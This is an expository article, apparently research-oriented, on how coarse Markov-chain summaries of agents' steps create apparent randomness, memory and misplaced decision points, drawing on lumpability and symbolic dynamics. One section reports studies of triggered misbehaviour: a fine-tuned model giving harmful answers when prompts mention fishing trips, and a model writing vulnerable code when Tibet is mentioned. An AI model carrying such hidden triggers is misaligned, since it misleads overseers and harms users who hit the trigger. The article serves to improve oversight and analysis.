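# How coarse summaries of an agent's behavior create apparent randomness, memory and decision points

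## What is a coarse summary of an agent's behavior, and what can it get wrong?

A coarse summary of an agent's behavior replaces each detailed step with one label from a short list, such as "edit" or "test", and then reports how often one label follows another. An agent here is any system that acts in a sequence of steps, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model that repeatedly sends commands to software tools and receives their output. People make such summaries because the raw records are too long to read. For instance, *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) summarizes 2,000 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, which average 87 steps each and total about 174,000 steps, in a state diagram with 25 states.

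Labels also make different agents comparable. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) wrote a parser to compare 125 agent set-ups whose tools have different names and formats. It sorted every tool call in 143,209 runs into one of ten categories. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, did much the same with six categories and 64,380 runs. In their scheme, a plain text search from the command line and a framework's own code-search tool both count as exploration. Comparisons on this scale need shared labels, but the resulting diagram then depends on the labels as well as on the agent, and a reader can easily mistake an effect of the labels for a trait of the agent.

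### Steps, labels and chains

A *trajectory* is the ordered record of one run. Ma and colleagues write it as a list of turns, where each turn holds the model's reasoning (if the software exposes it), the action, and the response to that action. In one turn, the reasoning might be that the bug may be in the date parser, the action might be to open that file, and the response might be the file's 200 lines.

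A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each possible next action. A thermostat that switches the heating on below 18 degrees and off otherwise has a policy in which every probability is 0 or 1.

The *full state* is everything that fixes the probabilities of what happens next. In snakes and ladders, it is the positions of the counters and whose turn it is, and the roll of the die then determines the next position. For a language-model agent, it includes the model's weights, its context (the text it currently has as input), its decoding settings (the rule for picking words from the model's probabilities) and its environment (the files, programs and servers the agent works with). Badertdinov and Golubev use the term "agent stack" for the base model, the program that runs the loop, the reasoning effort and the decoding settings. In their set-up, the stack stays the same during a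 run, while the context and the environment change from step to step.

A *summary map* assigns each full state, or each recorded step, one of a small set of *labels*. For example, a command that runs a test suite gets the label "test", regardless of how many tests the suite contains or whether they pass. Parsers sometimes assign the wrong label. Badertdinov and Golubev compared their parser's labels for 500 actions with the consensus of six language models, and the two agreed on the type of action 82.4% of the time. But the errors described below arise even when every label is correct.

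A *Markov chain* is a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other one. It has the *Markov property*, which means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. Snakes and ladders is an example, because how a counter reached square 40 makes no difference to where it is likely to go next. Analysts get a *fitted chain* by counting transitions in records. If "test" occurs 400 times and "edit" comes next 100 times, the fitted probability of moving from test to edit is 1/4. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a pipeline that clusters the steps of language-model agents into labels and then counts the transitions between them. The paper states that the chain is not expected to recover every hidden state of the agent. Counting always produces a Markov chain, even when the label sequence lacks the Markov property, so the pipeline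 includes tests of fit.

The *order* of a label sequence is the number of recent labels an observer needs to predict the next one as well as the whole label history would allow. A traffic light that repeats red, green, yellow has order one. One that repeats red, yellow, green, yellow has order two, because what follows yellow depends on the light before it. A Markov chain has order one by definition, but grouping its states can raise the order, and there may be no finite order. *Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* (2016) describes cases in which a grouped chain has some given order *k* as "rare".

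A *Markov decision process* adds choice to a Markov chain. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Snakes and ladders becomes a Markov decision process if the player can choose between two different dice before each throw and earns a point for winning. If the player's policy is fixed, the game is a Markov chain again.

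*Entropy* measures uncertainty. For outcomes with probabilities $p_i$, it is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, in bits. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, a certain outcome has 0, and four equally likely outcomes have 2. Ma and colleagues include an entropy among their measures of agent behavior, and in at least 88% of the configurations they could assess, lower entropy went with solving more tasks.

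### Why every label sequence has a Markov process underneath

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each possible next token. Suppose that it has a vocabulary of $T$ tokens and a context window of $K$, the most tokens it can take as input. Treat the sequence in the window as the state. To get the next state, draw a token from the model's probabilities and append it, dropping the oldest token if the window is full. The new state depends on the old one and on the draw, and on nothing earlier. From this Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, prove that any such model is equivalent to a Markov chain on

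$$T + T^2 + \dots + T^K$$

states. With two tokens and a window of three there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, and each can lead to only two others (or, for a window full of one repeated token, back to itself). For GPT-3, a model from 2020, the authors put the number of non-zero transition probabilities at about $10^{9632}$.

Their result covers only the model, but an agent also has an environment. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, give the environment its own state, which the model does not receive directly. The model's policy uses the history of observations, actions and rewards instead. *Agent Lightning* (2025), a paper on a method for training agents, similarly separates a snapshot of the whole agent from the part of it that the model receives as input.

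The argument extends to the context and the environment if we treat them together as one state. At each step, the model draws an action with probabilities that depend on the context. The environment then changes and returns some output, with probabilities that depend on its own state and the action. The program that runs the loop adds the action and the output to the context, and cuts or condenses older text if the window is full. The new pair of context and environment depends only on the old pair and chance, so the pair has the Markov property. Notes that the agent saved to disk an hour ago don't break this property, because the disk is part of the environment, as are any counters or queues that the program keeps.

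This result is easy to obtain, because almost any process becomes Markov if its state includes enough. A state this detailed also hardly ever recurs, so nobody could estimate its transition probabilities by counting. The result is useful for what it implies about labels. If $X_t$ is the full state at step $t$ and $g$ is the summary map, the label is $Y_t = g(X_t)$. (Where the label describes an action, the state has to include the latest action.) Every label sequence is therefore a function of a Markov process. *Geometric Aspects of Data-Processing of Markov Chains* (2022) notes that merging the states of a Markov chain generally gives a sequence that is not Markov; the exceptions are called lumpable. So we can't conclude anything about the agent from long memory in the labels alone, because an ordinary Markov process can produce such labels.

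Even logs that look complete rarely record the full state. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token and so should be deterministic. The tests varied only the type of graphics processor, the number of processors and the batch size (how many requests the system handles together), in twelve combinations. In a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations. Accuracy varied because adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different rounded totals, which can change the token picked when two are almost tied. In 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation for that model on that test fell to zero. An observer whose logs omit the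 hardware and batch size would attribute the variation to chance, although it comes from unrecorded parts of the full state.

The random seed determines the outcomes of the draws but doesn't change their probabilities, so it isn't part of the full state as defined above. If an agent samples its words at random, an observer who knows its full state therefore still can't be certain what it will say.

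### Two agents with the same diagram

Two invented coding agents show how much a fitted chain can miss. The fixed-schedule agent always takes the same five steps: edit, test, edit, test, submit. The coin-flipping agent edits, tests, and then tosses a fair coin. On heads it repeats these steps, and on tails it submits.

If each step is labeled "edit", "test" or "submit", 100 runs of the fixed-schedule agent contain 200 tests. An edit follows 100 of them and a submission follows the other 100, so the fitted chain moves from test to edit or from test to submit with probability 1/2 each. A test follows every edit. The coin-flipping agent has the same probabilities by construction, and its fitted chain approaches them over many runs.

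| | Fixed-schedule agent | Coin-flipping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Edit to test | 1 | 1 |
| Test to edit | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Test to submit | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Mean number of tests per run | 2 | 2 |
| Share of runs with one test | 0 | 1/2 |
| Share of runs with two tests | 1 | 1/4 |
| Share of runs with three or more | 0 | 1/4 |
| Entropy of the number of tests | 0 bits | 2 bits |

For the coin-flipping agent the number of tests follows a geometric distribution: one test with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8 and so on. An outcome with probability $2^{-k}$ contributes $k$ bits of surprise, so the entropy is

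$$H = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k \, 2^{-k} = 2 \text{ bits.}$$

A quicker way to get the same number is to multiply 1 bit per coin toss by the average of two tosses per run. The fixed-schedule agent's behavior has no uncertainty. But using its fitted chain as a simulator would produce the coin-flipping agent's behavior, so half of the simulated runs would stop after a single test, which the fixed-schedule agent never does.

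Any agent that alternates edits and tests, submits after a test, and averages two tests a run will produce the same diagram as these two agents, because exactly one test in each run leads to a submission and the rest lead back to an edit. The diagram gives the average number of tests per run, but not how that number varies between runs. Anyone who kept the full runs could quickly tell the two agents apart by comparing the runs' lengths.

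### Three errors

The first error is *apparent randomness*. For the fixed-schedule agent, the 1/2 next to "test" appears only because one label covers both the first test and the second. This is aggregation randomness, and it vanishes once the observer knows the full state. For the coin-flipping agent, the same 1/2 is residual randomness, which more detail about the state can't remove. An entropy can be split into these two parts, but not from the diagram alone. Allen and colleagues give a small example from reinforcement learning, a process with four states in which every action has a deterministic result. When they merge two of the states and choose actions at random, one action appears to lead back to a particular state half the time. Adding the previous step to the record returns the probability to 1.

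*Apparent memory* comes from the same loss of detail. Suppose the fixed-schedule agent edits again if the latest test failed and submits if it passed. On its task, the first edit never works and the second always does. The agent doesn't need to remember earlier steps. But the label "test" leaves out the result, so an observer who sees only the labels has to check whether there was an earlier test to predict the next step. This takes three labels, because the last two are "edit, test" in both cases. The label sequence therefore has order three (counting the start of the run as a label), even though the agent has no memory. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) works through a similar case, where after two states are merged, the same action reaches a given state with probability 1 or 0, depending on which action came before.

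An analyst who finds such dependence may also infer a *hidden mode*, an unobserved condition that persists over several steps, such as a strategy. That inference is sometimes correct, but here the summary left out a test result that was visible in the log.

A coarse summary can also produce *misplaced decision points*. "Test" is a branch point in both diagrams, a label from which more than one next label was observed. Readers may naturally take it as the place where the agent decides what to do next, which is correct for the coin-flipping agent. But if the fixed-schedule agent simply follows a script, the number of tests was settled before the first edit. Its commitment point, the step after which the later outcome no longer varies, is then at the very start. A supervisor who wanted to change how often this agent tests, and who stepped in after a test because the diagram branches there, would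 be looking for a choice where the agent makes none.

### Rare behavior with a trigger

For someone overseeing an agent, the most serious of these mistakes is treating a rare bad action as chance when it has a fixed trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. They then gave it everyday questions and remarks. The paper uses "misaligned" for a range of harmful conduct that includes lying and dangerous advice. None of the model's answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" were misaligned, but 8.7% were when "road trip" was changed to "fishing trip".

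Suppose now that one prompt in a hundred mentions fishing and that the overseer's labels do not record the topic. The pooled rate of bad answers is 0.087%, which looks like noise. But the rate depends on the mix of prompts, and a customer who runs a fishing fleet would see bad answers a hundred times as often. An overseer who saw only the pooled rate might reasonably collect more runs, estimate the rate precisely, and decide to accept it.

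Drawing a summary as a diagram can lose more information. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) shows agents' tool calls as a Markov chain but omits many of the transitions below 7.5% to keep the figure legible. This is sensible in a figure about typical behavior, but in a diagram meant for oversight, the same cutoff could remove a rare transition that matters.

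Knowing that a trigger is present seldom makes an agent's behavior certain, though. More than nine in ten answers about the fishing trip were fine. The effect can also be much weaker, as in CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a security company's test of the model DeepSeek-R1. The model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases at baseline, and in 27.2% when its instructions said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, a detail irrelevant to the task. The exact figures deserve some caution because a language model graded the code, and it was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code when compared with a human's scores for 85 responses. With a baseline that high, an overseer who saw only the pooled rate would have little reason to suspect that the location mattered.

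## How does a coarse summary make a predictable agent look random?

In the fishing example, the pooled rate of bad answers did not match the rate for either kind of prompt. Every probability in a fitted chain is a similar average, because a label covers many full states, each with its own probabilities for what comes next, and counting transitions by label pools them. If the agent always edits in some of those states and always submits in the others, its choice looks random when only the label is known.

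### The fitted probability is a weighted average

Take two labels, $z$ and $z'$, and a full state $x$ that has the label $z$. Let $p(z' \mid x)$ be the probability that the next full state has the label $z'$. If the agent visits $x$ a total of $N(x)$ times, about $N(x)\,p(z' \mid x)$ of those visits lead to $z'$. Adding these up over all the full states under $z$, and dividing by the total number of visits, gives the fitted probability:

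$$\hat p(z' \mid z) \approx \frac{\sum_{x:\,g(x)=z} N(x)\,p(z' \mid x)}{\sum_{x:\,g(x)=z} N(x)} = \sum_{x:\,g(x)=z} w(x)\,p(z' \mid x)$$

Here $w(x)$ is the share of visits to the label that were visits to $x$. The approximation improves as the records grow.

The fixed-schedule agent makes an edit with probability 1 after the first test and probability 0 after the second. These two full states have equal weight, so the average is 1/2. The coin-flipping agent makes an edit with probability 1/2 after every test, so its average is 1/2 whatever the weights are.

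The weights depend on the records as well as on the agent. Suppose the fixed-schedule agent has another script for hard tasks, with six rounds of editing and testing instead of two. It still leaves nothing to chance. But its fitted chain now changes with the mix of tasks:

| Share of hard tasks | Tests in 100 runs | Fitted probability of test to submit | Entropy of the label after a test |
|---|---|---|---|
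| 0% | 200 | 0.50 | 1.00 bits |
| 10% | 240 | 0.42 | 0.98 bits |
| 50% | 400 | 0.25 | 0.81 bits |
| 90% | 560 | 0.18 | 0.68 bits |

A developer who saw 0.42 last month and 0.18 this month might blame a software update, even though the only change was that users brought harder tasks. The weights are also based on visits, not runs. When half of the tasks are hard, the hard runs supply 300 of the 400 tests, so they have three times as much influence on the estimate as the easy runs.

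A change elsewhere in the agent can have the same effect. If a better editing tool makes more first edits succeed, tests pass more often, and the probabilities after "test" shift even though the agent responds to a pass or a failure exactly as before. The probabilities after a label are independent of the weights only if every full state under that label has the same probability of moving to each next label.

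### Splitting the uncertainty

The entropy of the next label divides exactly into residual randomness and aggregation randomness. Let $Z$ be the present label, $X$ the full state and $Z'$ the next label. The *conditional entropy* $H(Z' \mid Z)$ is the entropy of the next label, worked out separately for each present label and then averaged according to how often each one occurs. The *conditional mutual information* $I(Z'; X \mid Z)$ is the amount by which this uncertainty falls when an observer who knows the label also learns the full state:

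$$I(Z'; X \mid Z) = H(Z' \mid Z) - H(Z' \mid X, Z)$$

The summary map fixes the label once the full state is known, so anyone who knows $X$ also knows $Z$, and $H(Z' \mid X, Z)$ is the same as $H(Z' \mid X)$. Rearranging gives

$$H(Z' \mid Z) = H(Z' \mid X) + I(Z'; X \mid Z).$$

The first term on the right is residual randomness and the second is aggregation randomness. Neither can be negative. For a single label $z$, the second term is the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average of the separate entropies:

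$$H\Big(\sum_x w(x)\,p(\cdot \mid x)\Big) - \sum_x w(x)\,H\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

This is zero only if the merged states all have the same probabilities for the next label. Otherwise, averaging their distributions gives a more even one, and the observer sees uncertainty that none of the merged states has.

At the label "test", the fixed-schedule agent has no uncertainty in either full state, but averaging over the two states gives probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2, so its 1 bit of uncertainty comes entirely from aggregation. The coin-flipping agent already has 1 bit of uncertainty in every full state, and averaging adds none, so its 1 bit is all residual. Real agents probably fall between these two. For example, if an agent edits after 90% of failed tests and submits after 90% of passed ones, and half of its tests fail, the fitted probability of each action is again 1/2.

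| At the label "test" | Fitted probability of an edit | Residual randomness | Aggregation randomness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-schedule agent | 1/2 | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Agent that usually follows the result | 1/2 | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |
| Coin-flipping agent | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Counting transitions gives only the total. To separate the terms, an observer needs some access to the full state, for instance through replay (rerunning the agent from a saved full state).

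The same derivation works for the agent's next action $A$:

$$H(A \mid Z) = H(A \mid X) + I(A; X \mid Z)$$

Now the first term is the randomness of the policy alone. It can differ from the residual randomness of the next label because the environment may add randomness too. Suppose the labels record whether a test passed, and the test relies on a network connection that fails at random half of the time. An agent that always runs the test after an edit has 0 bits of uncertainty in its action and 1 bit in the label that follows. An overseer who wants to know how predictable the agent is, rather than the agent and network together, should use the version with actions.

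### Deterministic systems that look random

In the early 1990s, several groups trained recurrent neural networks, which feed their internal state back in at every step, to recognize formal languages. To find out what a network had learned, they clustered its internal states into regions, treated each region as one state of a simple machine, and recorded the transitions between them. This is much like fitting a chain to an agent's labeled steps. In *Fool's Gold* (1993), Kolen argued that the procedure can produce machines that don't exist in the network.

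Some of Kolen's examples are maps, which are deterministic rules that turn one number into the next. One map doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part, so 0.1 goes to 0.2, then to 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6. Kolen labeled each number A, B or C according to which third of the interval it was in. The step from 0.1 to 0.2 goes from A to A, but the step from 0.2 to 0.4 goes from A to B, so an observer who sees only the letters sees two possible successors for A, and likewise for B and C. If the starting numbers are evenly spread, each successor has probability 1/2, so every label has 0 bits of residual randomness and 1 bit of aggregation randomness.

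An observer could remove the fixed-schedule agent's apparent randomness by numbering the tests, but finer labels don't remove it from the doubling map. If the observer cuts the interval into 1,024 equal parts, doubling stretches each part across two parts, so every label still has two possible successors. In binary notation, doubling shifts the number's digits one place to the left. Each apparent coin toss is a digit that was in the number from the start but was too far to the right for the observer's labels to include.

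Kolen's network showed the same effect in three dimensions. It had three state units and one output, which was A if the first unit's activation was below zero and B otherwise. It had no input, so each state determined the next. Kolen started the network from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. For six steps, all the points gave the same output. At the seventh, they lay on both sides of the boundary between A and B, so their outputs differed. By step 17 the points were spreading along a sheet, and by step 50 they covered the attractor, the region where the network's states end up and stay. The greatest distance between two points grew exponentially, then leveled off as the points filled this region.

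An analyst who treated the ball as one state would therefore record several certain transitions and then a random one. The mistake is to group states because they are close together. Kolen points out that in automata theory, two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input, and the points in the ball do not. He thought it very difficult, and probably intractable, to tell a random system with few states from a deterministic one with many. Language models can be similarly sensitive, for instance to the rounding differences that Yuan and colleagues studied.

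Neat clusters are not much reassurance either. In *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, Kolen (1994) fed strings from a small artificial grammar to untrained networks with random weights. The internal states still formed clear clusters, arranged by the most recent input symbols, because each symbol maps all the states into a smaller region, whatever the task. Clusters of an agent's steps could likewise reflect little besides the latest tool output.

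### A spinning wheel with two labels or three

Kolen's other demonstration in *Fool's Gold* uses a system without chaos, a spinning bicycle wheel with a white dot on it. An observer looks at the dot at regular intervals and writes "r" if it is on the right and "l" if it is on the left. If one turn takes 10.4 intervals, each turn is recorded as five r's and five l's, five r's and six l's, or six r's and five l's. A wheel spinning at another speed gives different numbers but the same three patterns, which Kolen writes as $r^n l^n$, $r^n l^{n+1}$ and $r^{n+1} l^n$.

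If we pool the records of many wheels with different speeds, a machine that checks whether a sequence could have come from one of them has to count the r's and confirm that the number of l's matches to within one. A machine with a fixed number of states can't do this for every $n$, because it runs out of states to count with. The task needs a *context-free grammar*, the type of rule system that can also check whether every opening bracket has a closing one. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, there are three counts to match, which a context-free grammar can't do. The record then requires a more powerful *context-sensitive grammar*, even though only the observer's labels have changed.

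Pooling matters here as much as the labels do. A single wheel produces at most three patterns with two regions, or seven with three, and a small finite machine could generate them. But overseers of agents routinely pool runs. If an agent edits every file on a list and then tests every file on it, its records over many tasks would show $n$ edits followed by $n$ tests for many values of $n$. An analyst might conclude that the agent can count, when the list in its environment sets the number of edits and tests.

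### Well and badly placed boundaries

Symbolic dynamics is the branch of mathematics that studies continuous systems by replacing their states with symbols. A *generating partition* divides the states into labeled regions so that different trajectories always produce different symbol sequences. *The Symbolic Partition of Chaotic Flows Based on Ordinal Patterns* (2026) describes such a partition as the theoretical ideal, because the symbols then encode everything about the dynamics, including periodic orbits and entropy.

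The whole symbol sequence from a generating partition loses no information, but the next symbol can still be unpredictable. For the doubling map, a single cut at 1/2 is generating because the symbols spell out the binary digits of the starting number, yet after either symbol, the next is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A one-step diagram may also be inadequate, because, as *Causation entropy from symbolic representations of dynamical systems* (2015) notes, a generating partition need not be Markov.

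Experimenters often choose the boundary by eye. They might write 0 when the temperature of a fluid is below some threshold and 1 when it is above. Bollt, Stanford and colleagues (2000), in *Validity of threshold-crossing analysis of symbolic dynamics from chaotic time series*, worked out what a bad choice does. Their main case was the tent map,

$$f(x) = 1 - 2\,|x - 1/2|,$$

which sends both 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.8. A cut at 1/2 is generating and gives these two numbers different symbols. A cut at 3/8 gives them the same symbol, and since their futures are identical, nothing later in the record can separate them. In the terms of *Estimating good discrete partitions from observed data*, one stretch of symbols then corresponds to more than one distinct orbit.

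Moving the cut also changes the fitted chain. If the states are evenly spread, all the transition probabilities are 1/2 with the cut at 1/2, but with the cut at 3/8, a state above the cut stays above it with probability 0.7. An observer might report that the system tends to persist in its upper range, which is true of the range above 3/8 but not of the range above 1/2.

To measure the damage, Bollt and colleagues used *topological entropy*, the rate at which the number $N_n$ of different symbol sequences grows with their length $n$:

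$$h_T = \limsup_{n \to \infty} \frac{\ln N_n}{n}$$

With the cut at 1/2, every sequence of the two symbols occurs, so $N_n = 2^n$ and the entropy is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. For each of 1,024 positions of the cut, they counted the sequences of 4 to 18 symbols in a trajectory of about a million points. A misplaced cut typically lowered the entropy, which fell to zero at the ends of the interval, where only one symbol is left.

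The fall was not steady, however. If "a" stands for a state below the cut and "b" for one above it, the sequence abbba occurs with the cut at 3/8, is impossible at 5/16, and occurs again at 1/4, so a worse cut can have a higher entropy than a better one. Bollt and colleagues found similar curves for the Hénon map, a two-dimensional chaotic system, and for measurements of an oscillating chemical reaction.

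Coarse labels can lower topological entropy, even though they made the fixed-schedule agent look more random than it is. The fitted chain's entropy is too high because the chain uses only the latest label to predict the next. Topological entropy depends on whole sequences of labels, and there a bad partition can only lose distinctions that the system makes.

For most chaotic systems, finding a generating partition was still an open problem when Bollt and colleagues wrote. One approach builds the partition from the system's unstable periodic orbits, which are paths that repeat exactly until a slight disturbance pushes the system off them. People who summarize language-model agents face a similar problem whenever they divide a continuous quantity into two categories. If an analyst labels a step "long reasoning" when it exceeds 500 words, the resulting probabilities depend on that cutoff.

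### Is randomness at the coarse level ever real?

Many philosophers hold that when the full state determines what happens next, any probability strictly between 0 and 1 measures the observer's ignorance. List and Pivato (2015), in *Emergent Chance*, call this the orthodox view and name Karl Popper, David Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer among its defenders. Random utility models in economics can be read in a similar way. A commuter may have definite reasons for taking the bus one day and the car another, and the model's random term stands for the reasons the economist didn't measure.

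One argument for the orthodox view starts from the premise that a person who learns that the chance of an edit is 1/2 should be exactly half confident of an edit, whatever else they know about the past. But anyone who knows that the fixed-schedule agent has tested only once should be certain of an edit, so the 1/2 for that agent is not a chance. The argument doesn't rule out the coin-flipping agent's 1/2 as a chance, because nothing in that agent's full state favors heads or tails.

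List and Pivato accept the argument for full states but reject it for labels. In their account, a label-level probability applies only to histories of labels, and asking for its value given the full state is a "category mistake" that mixes two levels of description. Their example is the tent map with its interval cut at 1/2. There are $2^t$ label histories of length $t$, and each comes from an interval of starting points with length $1/2^t$. It is natural to give every history the same chance, which makes the labels equivalent to tosses of a fair coin. They show that some chance remains however finely one divides the interval, as long as the number of parts is finite.

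But they count a coarse probability as a chance only if it stays strictly between 0 and 1 given the complete history at that level. Otherwise, it reflects only ignorance. The fixed-schedule agent's 1/2 does not meet this criterion, because "edit, test" always leads to an edit and "edit, test, edit, test" always leads to a submission. So even they should find no chance in this agent. The coin-flipping agent's probability does meet it, because it stays at 1/2 after any history that ends in a test.

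The two views differ on a third kind of agent. Suppose that after each test an agent applies a fixed scrambling calculation to the text of its task and the number of tests so far, then edits if the result is even and submits if it is odd. It does nothing at random, but over many different tasks its label sequences would look just like the coin-flipping agent's, and no history of labels would make the next one certain. By the entropy split, its 1 bit at "test" is entirely aggregation randomness, since the task's text is part of the full state. There is also no chance here on the orthodox view, whereas List and Pivato's account allows a real chance of 1/2 at the level of labels.

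In defense of their account, List and Pivato describe a gambler who throws two dice. Suppose that the physics of dice is deterministic. The probability of a double one is 1/36 both for the next throw and for a throw that has already landed behind a screen. The gambler can learn the result of the landed throw by looking behind the screen, but no record of past throws reveals the result of the next one. List and Pivato argue that someone who attributes both probabilities to ignorance can't distinguish the two cases. For agents, the corresponding difference is between a finished run whose log nobody has read and a run that has yet to start. The orthodox view, which attributes both probabilities to ignorance, seems able to describe this real difference without mentioning chance, because reading the log is enough to learn how the finished run went, while predicting the new run requires the full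 state.

List and Pivato's rule against mixing levels matters more for oversight. It requires someone to stay at the level of labels only if they already work there. List and Pivato give good practical reasons for working at a high level, such as missing information, chaos and the amount of computation that details require, and these apply well to dice and weather. But an overseer of the scrambling agent has the task's text in the log and could predict every step by doing the calculation. List and Pivato state that their chances are relative to a level, so a chance of 1/2 among the labels is no reason for the overseer to stop looking for a rule beneath them. The trigger in the model that gave bad answers about fishing trips was a rule of this kind.

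Werndl (2009), in *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?*, counts a deterministic system and a random process as observationally equivalent if they have the same possible observations and the same probabilities for whole sequences of them. The fixed-schedule and coin-flipping agents have matching diagrams but are not equivalent by this standard, because only one of them ever submits after a single test. The scrambling agent comes much closer to being equivalent to the coin-flipping one, at least for an observer who sees only labels and never sees the same task twice.

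A coarse summary can make a deterministic system look exactly like a random one. Werndl's main example, the baker's system, moves a point around a square. Each step stretches the square to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle, and puts the right half on top of the left. An observer who notes only whether the point is on the left or the right gets a sequence with exactly the probabilities of fair coin tosses. With a finer grid, however fine, the observer gets a Markov chain in which each cell has two possible successors.

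Werndl also proves a more general result for deterministic systems that are ergodic (roughly, they can't be split into parts that never mix) and in which no part of the state space returns exactly onto itself after a fixed number of steps. For these systems, any finite set of two or more labels leaves at least one label with more than one possible successor. They include some systems that aren't chaotic, such as a wheel that turns by an irrational fraction of a circle between observations. An observer with a long record of the wheel's labels could still predict the next one almost every time.

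This result does not apply to the fixed-schedule agent. If that agent restarts after each submission, it cycles through five states, and if an observer numbers the steps, each label has only one successor. Any deterministic program with finite memory and no outside input eventually enters a cycle, but the cycle may be far too long for anyone to notice.

Putting the whole future record into the state also turns randomness into determinism, but trivially. Werndl calls this a "cheat", and List and Pivato, who use a similar construction, compare it to a world that consists of a book and a clock. In software, the book can be a file. The coin-flipping agent might read its tosses from a stored list or compute them from a random seed. Counting the list or seed as part of the full state would move the agent's 1 bit from residual to aggregation randomness. Any figure for residual randomness therefore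 depends on what the full state includes, and anyone reporting one should state whether the seed was included.

Werndl argues that if a process really is deterministic, the deterministic description is better, even when observation can't decide between the two. Werndl disagrees both with philosophers who call the descriptions equally good in such cases and with those who prefer the deterministic one because better instruments might always reveal more detail. If nobody can know whether the process is deterministic, the choice depends on other evidence, such as well-supported theories about how the system works. For a software agent, that evidence is often available, because the source code and decoding settings show whether a coin toss or a calculation follows each test.

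## When does a summary keep the Markov property?

Whether labels keep the Markov property depends on which full states share a label. In *Finite Markov Chains*, Kemeny and Snell (1976) call a Markov chain *lumpable* for a given grouping of its states if the labels form a Markov chain with the same transition probabilities for every starting distribution (the probability of each full state at the first step). Later work calls this *strong lumpability* to distinguish it from cases where the labels form a Markov chain only for certain starting distributions.

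### The condition for strong lumpability

Kemeny and Snell prove that a grouping is strongly lumpable if and only if all the full states under a label have the same total probability of moving to each label. If $g$ is the summary map and $p(z' \mid x)$ is the probability of moving from $x$ to any full state with the label $z'$, the condition is

$$g(x_1) = g(x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; p(z' \mid x_1) = p(z' \mid x_2) \quad \text{for every label } z'.$$

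The condition is necessary because the agent might start in $x_1$ for certain or in $x_2$ for certain, and the first transition must have the same probabilities either way. It is sufficient because knowing the earlier labels can only change the probability of each full state under the present label, and under the condition those states all have the same probabilities for the next label.

Kemeny and Snell's running example is the weather in the Land of Oz, which never has two nice days in a row:

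| Today | Rain tomorrow | Nice tomorrow | Snow tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Nice | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Snow | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Rain and snow can share the label "bad" because a nice day follows either with probability 1/4. It doesn't matter that rain tends to be followed by more rain and snow by more snow. Nice days and snow can't share a label, because rain follows a nice day with probability 1/2 and a snowy day with probability 1/4.

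Strong lumpability means that aggregation randomness is zero. *Coupling Markov chains with a common image chain* (2026) lists aggregation, projection, collapsing and bisimulation among the other names for this idea, though bisimulation often also covers an agent's actions and rewards.

### Why an arbitrary grouping usually fails

The condition requires many exact equalities. Suppose an analyst sorts 1,000 full states under ten labels. Each full state has ten probabilities, one for each label the next state could have, and nine of them are free because the ten add up to 1. If one state under each label serves as the reference, the other 990 must each match nine numbers, which makes 8,910 equalities. Choosing convenient labels such as "edit" and "test" does not make these equalities hold.

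*Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (Geiger and Temmel, 2012) cites a proof by Gurvits and Ledoux that lumpable chains are "nowhere dense" among all chains. Roughly, they don't fill any region of the space of possible probabilities, and a tiny change can make a lumpable chain unlumpable. But not every failure matters. If two merged states lead to an edit with probabilities 0.500 and 0.501, the grouping fails the theorem's condition, but detecting the difference would take a very long record.

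Symmetry is one reason the equalities might hold anyway. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) derives lumpability from permutations of the states that leave all the transition probabilities unchanged. States that these permutations map to one another can share a label. For example, if a coding agent behaves the same whatever a project calls its variables, a summary can ignore the names. But whether a language model has such a symmetry has to be tested. DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code more often when its instructions mentioned Tibet, a detail most analysts would have left out of their labels.

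### An agent that seems to get stuck

Suppose an agent either writes code or reads files, one page per step. State A is writing, B is reading a short file and C is reading a long one. From A it goes to B or C with probability 1/2 each. From B it returns to A with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays in B. From C it returns to A with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays in C. The probabilities for each state are fixed, so the agent has no memory beyond its present state.

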